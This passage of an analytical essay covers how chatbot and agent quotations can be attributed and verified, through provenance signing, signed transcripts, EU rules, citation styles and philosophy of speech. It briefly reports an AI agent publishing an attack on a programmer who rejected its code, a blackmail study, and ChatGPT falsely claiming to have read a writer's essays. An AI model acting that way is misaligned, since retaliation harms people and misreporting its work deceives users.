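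In a PROV record for MJ Rathbun, each edit of SOUL.md would create a new entity, and the run that produced the attack would be linked to a specific version. PROV also has a relation for delegation, which W3C defines as assigning authority and responsibility to an agent to carry out an activity. This relation could have been used to record that MJ Rathbun acted for its operator. But PROV does not require a signature, so the operator could have falsified the record as easily as SOUL.md.

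### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has a standard that requires signatures. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how the standard applies to AI. A program lists statements about a file, called assertions, and adds a hash of the file. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing even one character of the data produces a completely different string. The signer then signs the list with a private key. The signed package is called a manifest, known publicly as a Content Credential.

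The manifest for a new AI-generated file must include the time, the tool and a code meaning that a trained model created the content. A further assertion can name the model and describe the degree of human involvement. One value for the degree of involvement is "prompt_guided", which means that somebody wrote a prompt but doesn't include its text.

The manifest can also contain the prompt, reference images and settings, each listed as an input. C2PA calls these inputs "essential provenance information" but leaves them optional. It warns that prompts may contain personal data and says that anyone who embeds a prompt should have its author's consent.

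A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the assertions are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. A company could sign a manifest containing a made-up prompt, and it would pass every check. C2PA separates the assertions a signer takes responsibility for from those it merely gathered. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, text a user typed belongs in the second group if the signer does not want to take responsibility for it.

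### Copied text and photographed screens

Content Credentials began with pictures, video and sound. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text documents in February, with version 2.3 of its standard. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three methods in version 2.4 of the standard for attaching a manifest to text. A web page can contain the manifest or a link to it in its code, and a structured file can hold it in a comment. For ordinary text, a program adds the manifest to the end as invisible characters.

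Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, which usually change how the preceding character looks. A byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one value, and a string of selectors can encode any file. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add at least 5,000 invisible characters to the sentence "Machines should replace humanity."

These invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting. Copying the whole reply normally includes the manifest, but copying only the first sentence of a longer reply leaves it behind. Someone who copies just the end may get the characters too, but the hash covers the whole reply, so a checking tool should report a mismatch. Retyping the words removes the manifest.

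A screenshot or a photograph of the screen also loses the manifest, because the picture contains only what was visible. For images, C2PA recommends that the publisher store a copy of the manifest online and either hide a watermark in the picture or record the picture's fingerprint, so that people can find the manifest again after a social network has stripped it out. This would work badly for a short quotation, because thousands of chats might contain the same four words and a search for them could return the wrong prompt.

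A camera that supports C2PA might sign a photograph of a screen. The signature would support the true claim that a camera took the picture, but some viewers would take it as proof that a chatbot had produced the words.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found more basic weaknesses. They could replace the timestamp on a signed image without any of the checking tools detecting the change. A photographer had also shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated picture. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but more than six months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. A signed image from Arizona's election authorities passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

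Their examples are images, but signed text depends on the same kinds of certificates and timestamps. A false timestamp could make a reply seem to predate a change to the system prompt, which would have mattered in the Grok incidents. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence until its designers fix these problems.

### How to sign a transcript so that gaps show

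Even a perfect signature on one reply would not show what came before it. A company could instead sign the whole conversation in a way that lets the user publish part of it and shows where text was left out. In Cole's six-message chat, for example, the burglary advice is in the fifth message, and his requests for help with a detective story are in the second and fourth.

1. The company numbers the messages and generates a long random string for each. It hashes the number, the random string and the text together. If H is the hash function, rᵢ the random string and mᵢ the text of message i, then hᵢ = H(i, rᵢ, mᵢ).
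2. It combines the number of messages and the six hashes into one: R = H(6, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆).
3. It signs R, together with the date, and gives Cole the signature and the random strings.
4. Cole publishes the second, fourth and fifth messages with their random strings. For the other three he publishes only the hashes.
5. A reader hashes the three visible messages, combines all six hashes and checks that the result matches the signed R.

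If it matches, the reader knows that nobody has altered the three messages and that they were the second, fourth and fifth of six. The reader can't see the text of the other three. Without the random strings, a reader could guess that the first message was "Hello! How can I help you today?", hash that text, and check whether the result matched the first message's hash.

If someone published only the fifth message, the reader would see five gaps, one of them directly before the burglary advice. Renumbering the messages to hide the gaps would change R, and the signature would no longer match. Readers still couldn't tell which gaps mattered, because the chatbot's greeting to Cole and his request for a story would both appear as blanks. Someone would have to ask for the missing text, as an opponent can under Rule 106.

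For long chats, the company can build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, then pairing the results until one hash is left. Proving that a message belongs to a chat of 1,000 messages would then take about 10 extra hashes instead of 999.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a fuller system of this kind in *VCT*. They point to United States v. Rinderknecht, in which investigators cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. In such cases, courts have to trust seized devices or company logs. VCT chains each question and answer to the previous pair, and the user and the company both sign a hash that covers the entire account, so neither can later deny the record. For 21 kilobytes of conversation, the security data added only 0.9% to storage, so storage is not a good reason for companies to avoid signing transcripts.

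Unlike the method above, VCT handles partial sharing by putting the messages a user selects into a new chain, which both sides sign. The recipient can check that nobody altered the selection or removed anything from it. But the new chain contains only the selected messages, so the recipient could not tell from it alone that Cole had left out a message between them.

### What a signed transcript does not prove

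If the company signs only the visible messages, readers can't learn anything about the system prompt from the signature. VCT's record of each exchange has fields for the question, the answer, the model's settings, uploaded files and the time, but no separate field for a system prompt. Saved memories and custom instructions raise the same problem.

The company could fix this by adding a hash of the hidden instructions, h₀, before the first message. Readers would learn that the instructions existed without seeing them, and a court could later order the company to reveal the text, then check it against the hash. If xAI had signed its replies this way and released the random string, anyone could also have checked whether the system prompt published on GitHub was the one behind a "MechaHitler" post.

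The company would still choose what to hash. It could sign one system prompt and give the model another, and only someone with access to its servers could find out.

Signatures on single chats also do not show whether the user made other attempts. A user could ask the plain question in 200 separate chats and publish the one that produced the hostile line, complete and correctly signed. VCT partly addresses this by keeping regenerated replies as separate branches and leaving a trace when a user deletes a conversation. However, the account's combined hash is the same length for one chat as for 200, so the company would also have to sign the number of chats. The user could still hide attempts by opening a second account.

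### Logging and marking under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with logs in Article 12 and with marks on AI-generated content in Article 50.

Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, such as many that employers use to select job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and these contents include the input that led to a match. It does not require every log to contain the prompt and the reply. Being a chatbot does not by itself make a system high-risk, and Article 12 does not give the public access to anyone's logs.

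The duty does not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is already in force. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems new to the market had to comply from 2 August 2026, and older ones by 2 December 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the extra time did not apply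 to the article's other duties, such as those of companies whose systems interact directly with people.

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*, people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it or it is under editorial control. A newspaper with an editor will therefore often not need to label such text.

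The code of practice came out on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026), and it sets out practical ways to comply with Article 50. Companies do not have to follow it, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

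None of this shows a reader what the user asked. "Machines should replace humanity" could get the same mark whether it answered a plain question, opened a villain's speech or filled the blank in a forced choice. The mark is equally likely in all three cases, so it doesn't help a reader tell which one occurred.

The mark could be misleading if the user had told the model to repeat the sentence, because it would describe a person's words as AI-generated. Article 50 exempts systems that do not substantially alter what they receive, so a repeated sentence might not need a mark. But a program that automatically marks all of a chatbot's output would probably mark it anyway.

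The mark still helps readers who want to know whether a person or a program produced a text, but it adds little to a quotation already labeled "ChatGPT".

### Citation styles and newsrooms

Students and scholars have had rules for quoting chatbots for several years. The two main American styles, from the Modern Language Association (MLA) and the American Psychological Association (APA), treat the prompt differently.

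MLA style includes the prompt in the reference. MLA's editors revised their guidance in August 2025, and Texas Christian University's *Generative AI References in MLA Style* (2026) gives an example that begins "“Describe the symbolism of the ruined statue in Ozymandias” prompt" and then lists the tool, model, company and date. Oklahoma State University's *AI in Academic Research and Writing* says the prompt belongs in the title of the source if the writer has not already given it in the text. MLA also prefers a shareable link to the conversation, according to St. Charles Community College's *MLA AI*. A reference to the villain's line would start with the request for a villain, so readers would understand the quotation even if the link stopped working.

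APA's current format, from September 2025, uses the title of the chat. The University of Nevada, Reno gives the example "Feminist data theories", followed by a link. That title gives the topic but not the question asked. A chat called "Future of machines" could contain any of the four prompts. Texas Christian University's *Generative AI References in APA Style* (2026) does better with a title that starts "Response to the prompt" and quotes the request.

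APA used to give clearer guidance on showing the prompt. It told writers to include the prompt in their text and recommended making the full conversation available, according to Murdoch University's *AI Generated Content*. The newer format relies more on a shared link, which can omit custom instructions and attached files. Writers may also leave out the specific chat for privacy reasons, according to Augusta University.

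Readers can't replace a missing transcript by trying the prompt themselves, because the reply will probably differ, as Uppsala University's *Cite using APA* points out. Neither style's standard reference has a place for the number of attempts or the system prompt.

The styles also differ on authorship. MLA does not treat the AI tool as an author, while APA lists the company as the author. If a student wrote a sentence and told ChatGPT to repeat it, APA style would have the student cite OpenAI as the author.

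Newsroom rules on AI mostly concern journalists' own use of it. In 2023, for example, the Associated Press told its staff to treat a model's output as unvetted source material. This is good advice for accuracy, and checking quotations against their source would have kept *Ars Technica* from printing invented ones. But a reporter could follow it, confirm that a chatbot produced the villain's line, and still print the line without the request. Newsrooms already expect reporters to quote people in context. One sentence in their style guides could extend that expectation to chatbots by requiring the prompt, or a fair summary of it, next to any quoted output.

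### Published prompt lists in research

Researchers often publish every prompt in an appendix or with their code. The 2025 blackmail study did this, and Lynch and colleagues released all the transcripts from their 2026 case studies. This is relatively easy for researchers because they can run one prompt 100 times and print it only once, with the settings and a count of the results, and because invented characters such as Kyle have no privacy to protect.

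These lists let critics examine the exact wording, but they usually contain only the final prompts. A paper that claims a model often behaves in some way should also report the discarded prompts, or at least how many there were and how the researchers chose the final ones.

### Full disclosure or a short statement

Outside research, publishing everything can expose private information. People tell chatbots about their health, families and employers, and a prompt embedded in a file goes wherever the file goes. C2PA allows a creator to keep a detailed manifest private and publish a redacted one that records the redaction. C2PA also acknowledges that a publisher may want to replace the manifest entirely, although it generally advises against this. Readers of the new version might not know that the file had ever contained a prompt.

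Length is a problem even when nothing is private. Few people would read months of chat, or an agent's log of several thousand steps, to understand one sentence. A company that releases everything can also bury the one instruction that matters.

Operators may regard their system prompts as trade secrets, since a competitor could copy them. This justifies keeping some of the text private, but not hiding an instruction that determined the answer. If a website told its model to play a machine at war with humans, the website could disclose that instruction and keep the rest private. xAI has published its prompts, which suggests that not every business needs to keep them secret.

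Newspapers should not print dangerous context, such as a prompt that reliably gets instructions for a weapon out of a model, or the details of suicide methods in the Raine chats. A researcher could instead describe the prompt in general terms, publish a hash of it, and show the text to the developer or a trusted reviewer. The hash would later prove that the researcher had not changed the prompt after the criticism began.

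For most quotations, a short context statement would be enough. For the villain's line, it could read: "Asked to write the opening line of a robot villain's speech, ChatGPT produced this on its first attempt on 1 December. The user had no custom instructions, and we have not seen OpenAI's system prompt." In about 35 words, readers learn what the user asked, how many attempts there were and what remains unknown, and they see this alongside the quotation.

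Its weakness is that readers have to trust the writer. Someone willing to crop out a prompt could also lie about it. A signed transcript would let readers check the request and see any gaps, though they would still have to take the writer's word for the number of attempts.

The statement and the transcript therefore work best together, with the statement next to the quotation and the transcript available separately. The writer should decide how much to release based on what they conclude from the output. A joke about a chatbot's bad poem needs very little. A claim that a company's model encourages violence could damage the company or frighten the public, so the writer should keep the full transcript, report every attempt and let an independent person examine whatever is too private or dangerous to print.

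## Who is speaking: the answers compared across the cases

People can disagree about who said the words in a transcript even when it is complete and signed. Philosophers and litigants have given four main answers: the user, the company behind the system, the model or a character it plays, and nobody. Three cases show how these answers differ.

- A user tells a chatbot to repeat "Machines should replace humanity."
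- A parent asks a chatbot who runs the local school. The reply names the head teacher, Ms Doyle, and adds that she has a conviction for theft. She has none.
- An agent such as MJ Rathbun publishes an attack on a programmer while its operator is away.

### The user

When a phone reads a text message aloud, the person who sent the message is speaking, not the phone. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives this example of a device that passes on human testimony. The argument for treating the user as the speaker extends the idea to chatbots. The user decides what to ask for, whether to accept the result and whether to send it to anyone. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a letter of complaint, changes two sentences and signs it has made the complaint.

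This works for dictated words but not for the claim about Ms Doyle. It makes the parent her accuser, although the parent asked an innocent question and knew nothing about any theft. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT to a spellchecker in *Walters* had the same weakness.

An unattended agent may have no user. As far as the public record shows, the agent MJ Rathbun wrote its post attacking Scott Shambaugh in response to his message refusing its code. If writing the prompt were enough to make someone the speaker, Shambaugh would be the speaker of the post attacking him.

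### The company behind the system

The philosopher Philip Nickel imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She says the words, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Philosophers call the daughter a proxy. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes Nickel's conclusion that responsibility for artificial speech lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

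Two other philosophers, Green and Michel, apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses every fine in advance, so a fine is the department's act even if no officer has read it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* adds related support from the theory of meaning by arguing that a model's output can be true or false because of what its designers intended the system to do.

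Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious counterpart to the father. Nobody at OpenAI sends ChatGPT to give a particular user a particular message, and the company has not promised to stand behind all of its output.

Löhr goes further, using an imaginary home assistant called Alexa 2.0 that keeps learning after the customer buys it. If a customer orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon should apologize, because Alexa only passed on the order. But if Alexa wrongly says the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to blame Amazon, which neither controlled that sentence nor could have predicted it.

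The argument is weaker for an ordinary chatbot, because chatting with it does not normally retrain the model. A company that can't predict exactly what its model will produce can still test it and correct errors after a complaint, as the Munich court expected of Google. Löhr also accepts that Amazon should apologise if Alexa produces racist remarks, even though Amazon would not have predicted them.

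The company is the most plausible speaker of the claim about Ms Doyle, since it built or presented the system and nobody else supplied the accusation. But it is absurd to treat the company as the speaker of words that a user dictated. One user could make OpenAI declare that machines should replace humanity, and another could make it declare the opposite a minute later.

With an unattended agent, it may not even be clear which company to name. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, had switched between several developers' models. The operator is a better candidate for the speaker than any of those developers. But if the operator's denial is true, the operator neither wrote nor read the attack, and calling it the operator's statement would be inaccurate.

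### The model, or a character it plays

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. The chatbot's hidden instructions outline the part, and each new message can add to or overwrite that outline. Users can therefore coax the chatbot into a part its designers never intended, sometimes without noticing.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor knows the part in advance. Suppose a person plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the player then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so there was no fixed object during the game. Shanahan and colleagues think the characters a chatbot plays work the same way. At any point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so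 far, and each new sentence rules some out.

They conclude that a model has no "true authentic voice" that a clever prompt could expose. If they are right, a hostile sentence does not reveal a hidden self, though it does show that the model can play a hostile character. Their paper concerns base models, which have not yet been trained to be polite assistants, and they were unsure how well their account would apply after that training.

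In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers looks for something more stable and argues that people are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that thing. Very simple systems can meet this standard. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment.

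Chalmers still has to say which thing has the quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasoning:

- It can't be the model, because the same model behaves in wildly different ways in different conversations. A model is also an abstract object that doesn't change as a conversation goes on.
- It can't be a piece of hardware. Servers in New York, Texas and California may each handle one step of a conversation, and each server may be handling many other conversations too.
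- The model as it runs in a single conversation is a better candidate, but a company can switch models halfway through.
- Chalmers therefore chooses the "thread", a series of runs in which each one takes over the conversation history from the last.

Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, replies that there is no lasting speaker. On his account, little except the transcript connects one step to the next, so the impression of a lasting partner is an illusion.

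Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model passes far more than the transcript from one step to the next. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicts the token after the first 100, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. They prefer to identify the relevant individual with the model running in one conversation rather than with Chalmers's thread, but they also take seriously the possibility that it is a persona, such as the helpful assistant that a company trains. The 64,000 links show that a great deal of information is passed on, but not whether it belongs to anyone.

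Congdon's objection bears more directly on quotation. If a user tells the model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, so Congdon doubts that they describe a psychological state at all. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example of how unsettled the speaker can be. Researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a human role and asked whether it was a language model. It replied that it was, "but I'm also an engineer". When they altered its internal activity to move it away from its usual assistant character, it denied being a language model.

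Philosophers also disagree about what a character is. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that a character can have a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well, while the model only simulates the character. *Fictionalism about Personas* treats the characters as fictional. If that is right, the villain's claim that machines should replace humanity is made only within a fiction, like Hamlet's claim that Denmark is a prison.

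A character is the most natural speaker for an unattended agent, which can have a name, a memory and a written personality that last for weeks. Chalmers's view has an odd consequence for the claim about Ms Doyle. If ten parents asked the same question in ten chats and got the same false answer, ten different speakers would have accused her. Her complaint would be about the company's product, which all ten speakers had in common.

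When a user dictates the words, attributing them to a character doesn't help explain them. If a reader invented a character who thinks that machines should replace humanity, the only evidence for that character would be the sentence itself, which the user wrote.

### Nobody

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence needs a speaker's intentions to settle what it means. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that, which would make her sentence true. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false, because she meant the animal. If a language model generated the same sentence, it would have no intention behind it, so there would be no fact about which kind of bat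 the sentence meant.

They extend this to words that seem unambiguous. Any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and they think only a speaker's intentions determine which one is in use.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn reach the narrower conclusion that current chatbots don't assert anything. On their account, a speaker must be open to sanctions to assert something, which requires that losing credibility would be bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nothing is bad for it, so it asserts nothing. They think the same is true of current chatbots.

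Another way to deny that chatbots assert anything is to treat the conversation as make-believe. According to Williams and Bayne, Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) treats the chatbot as a prop, like a cardboard box that children pretend is a fire engine.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the claim that meaning depends on intention, even when people speak. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Listeners tend to hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", even if the speaker explains that "her" meant Thatcher. They infer that the rules of English determine what the pronoun refers to, regardless of what the speaker meant.

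They also imagine three chatbots that produce identical conversations. One uses fast human workers to write its replies, another is a simple program that stitches replies together from existing texts, and the third is a language model. They argue critics should judge the words by the same standards in all three cases. The Thatcher example is evidence about pronouns and does not settle what "bat" means. But their broader point is persuasive, because the claim about Ms Doyle would be just as false whichever of the three produced it.

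Stone and Stojnić leave open whether a chatbot means anything by its words. This allows a more moderate version of the "nobody" answer, in which a chatbot's sentence has its ordinary meaning but nobody has asserted it.

Williams and Bayne think even that goes too far. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may not fully understand the words, the listener's mind or the rules of conversation. They call this proto-assertion and argue that chatbots do it too. Chatbots often defend, explain or withdraw what they have said, which the thermometer cannot do.

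This reasonably describes chatbots that have some but not all of a speaker's abilities. But it doesn't help Ms Doyle, who needs to know whom to ask for a correction.

The view that outputs are meaningless gives the least plausible result in her case. If the sentence means nothing, it is not false, and she has nothing to correct. The moderate version avoids this problem. It also handles dictated words well, because it denies that the chatbot asserted the sentence but leaves open whether the user did. In the case of the unattended agent, it is at most correct that nobody asserted the attack on the programmer. That would not explain how the attack got onto the internet or who should take it down.

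### Comparing the actual prompt with neutral ones

Measurement could settle part of the disagreement about dictated and volunteered words. Let a be the percentage of runs in which a claim appears under the actual prompt, and let n be the average percentage under a set of neutral prompts on the same subject. A simple measure of how much the prompt accounts for the claim is

prompt's share = (a − n) / a

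Suppose a chatbot accuses Ms Doyle of theft in 90% of runs under one user's prompt, but in 1% under neutral prompts. The prompt's share of the accusations is (90 − 1)/90, or about 99%. Quoting the accusation without the prompt would badly mislead readers.

Now suppose the claim appears in 90% of runs under the actual prompt and 85% under neutral ones. The share is (90 − 85)/90, or about 6%. The chatbot usually makes this accusation whatever people ask about her, so leaving out the prompt hardly matters.

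The formula is only an illustration. Shanahan and colleagues suggested a related test for false statements. If a chatbot gives a different answer each time someone regenerates the reply, it is probably making things up. If it keeps giving the same false answer, it may have learned the error in training. They would ask the same question in different contexts to expose a chatbot that is playing a deceiver. For instance, a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer might mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew.

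The result depends heavily on which prompts count as neutral. "Who runs the school?" might produce the accusation in 1% of runs, "Tell me about Ms Doyle" in 20%, and "Has Ms Doyle ever been in trouble?" in 60%. Using these prompts as the comparison gives shares of 99%, 78% and 33% respectively. A tester could pick the first prompt to blame the user or the last to blame the company, so testers should choose the neutral prompts before seeing any results and publish all of them.

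The number of runs matters too. Telling 90% from 85% reliably would take about 700 runs of each version.

A low share rules out the user's prompt as the explanation but does not identify another. The 85% could come from the model's training or from a system prompt telling it to warn people about Ms Doyle. To find out which, a tester would have to change only the system prompt.

Two causes can also work together, as users' extremist posts and Grok's instruction to match the tone of a thread probably did. Suppose 90% of replies are extremist with both, 2% with only the posts, and 1% with only the instruction. By the same formula, the instruction accounts for 98% of the extremist replies and the posts for 99%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because nearly every such reply needed both causes, so dividing the blame between company and user in proportion to them would be a mistake.

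A person can also cause an AI system to say something without being responsible for what it says. Asking "Is it true that Ms Doyle stole money?" could raise the chance of a false "yes" from 1% to 90%, but a worried parent who has heard a rumour does nothing wrong by asking.

### Cause, view and responsibility

"Who is speaking?" combines three questions: who caused the words, whose view they express, and who is responsible for any harm. Each question can have a different answer for the same output.

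Suppose now that Amir asked for the comic sketch in which Ms Doyle steals the school's Christmas fund, and Beth posted its line "Doyle took the money" as news. Amir's prompt caused the accusation, although the model picked the exact words. The line expresses the view of a character in the sketch, and neither Amir nor Beth has to believe it. Beth should answer for the harm, because she presented a joke as fact.

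Goffman's author and principal roughly match the questions about cause and view, but he did not design his scheme to decide who owes Ms Doyle a correction. The table gives the most plausible answers for the other cases.

| Output | Who or what caused the words | Whose view they express | Who should answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machines should replace humanity", on dictation | The user | The user's, if anyone's | Whoever presents it as the chatbot's own opinion |
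| The false claim about Ms Doyle | The model, as the company trained and set it up | Nobody's, except as a quasi-belief | The company that presented the answer |
| The unattended agent's attack | The model, its instructions and the event it reacted to | The agent's character, if anyone's | The operator who set it running, and perhaps the developer |

These answers can change with the facts. If an operator ordered the attack, the operator would probably be the answer to all three questions.

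Löhr would object to leaving the chatbot out of the last column. If Alexa 2.0 promises to buy a product on its release date and then doesn't, the customer wants an explanation from whoever made the promise. Amazon can check whether the software is working but may not be able to explain the failure. Löhr argues that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include some chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and prefers the broader idea.

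That might make sense of everyday conversations with chatbots, but it would do little for people harmed by an output. A chatbot has no money for damages, and the thread that Chalmers identifies as the speaker may end when the user closes the window.

Apologies have a similar problem. *beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities a real apology requires. Stone and Stojnić describe an exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT claimed to have read them and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it replied, "I owe you a full, honest response here," and then falsely implied it had read some of the essays.
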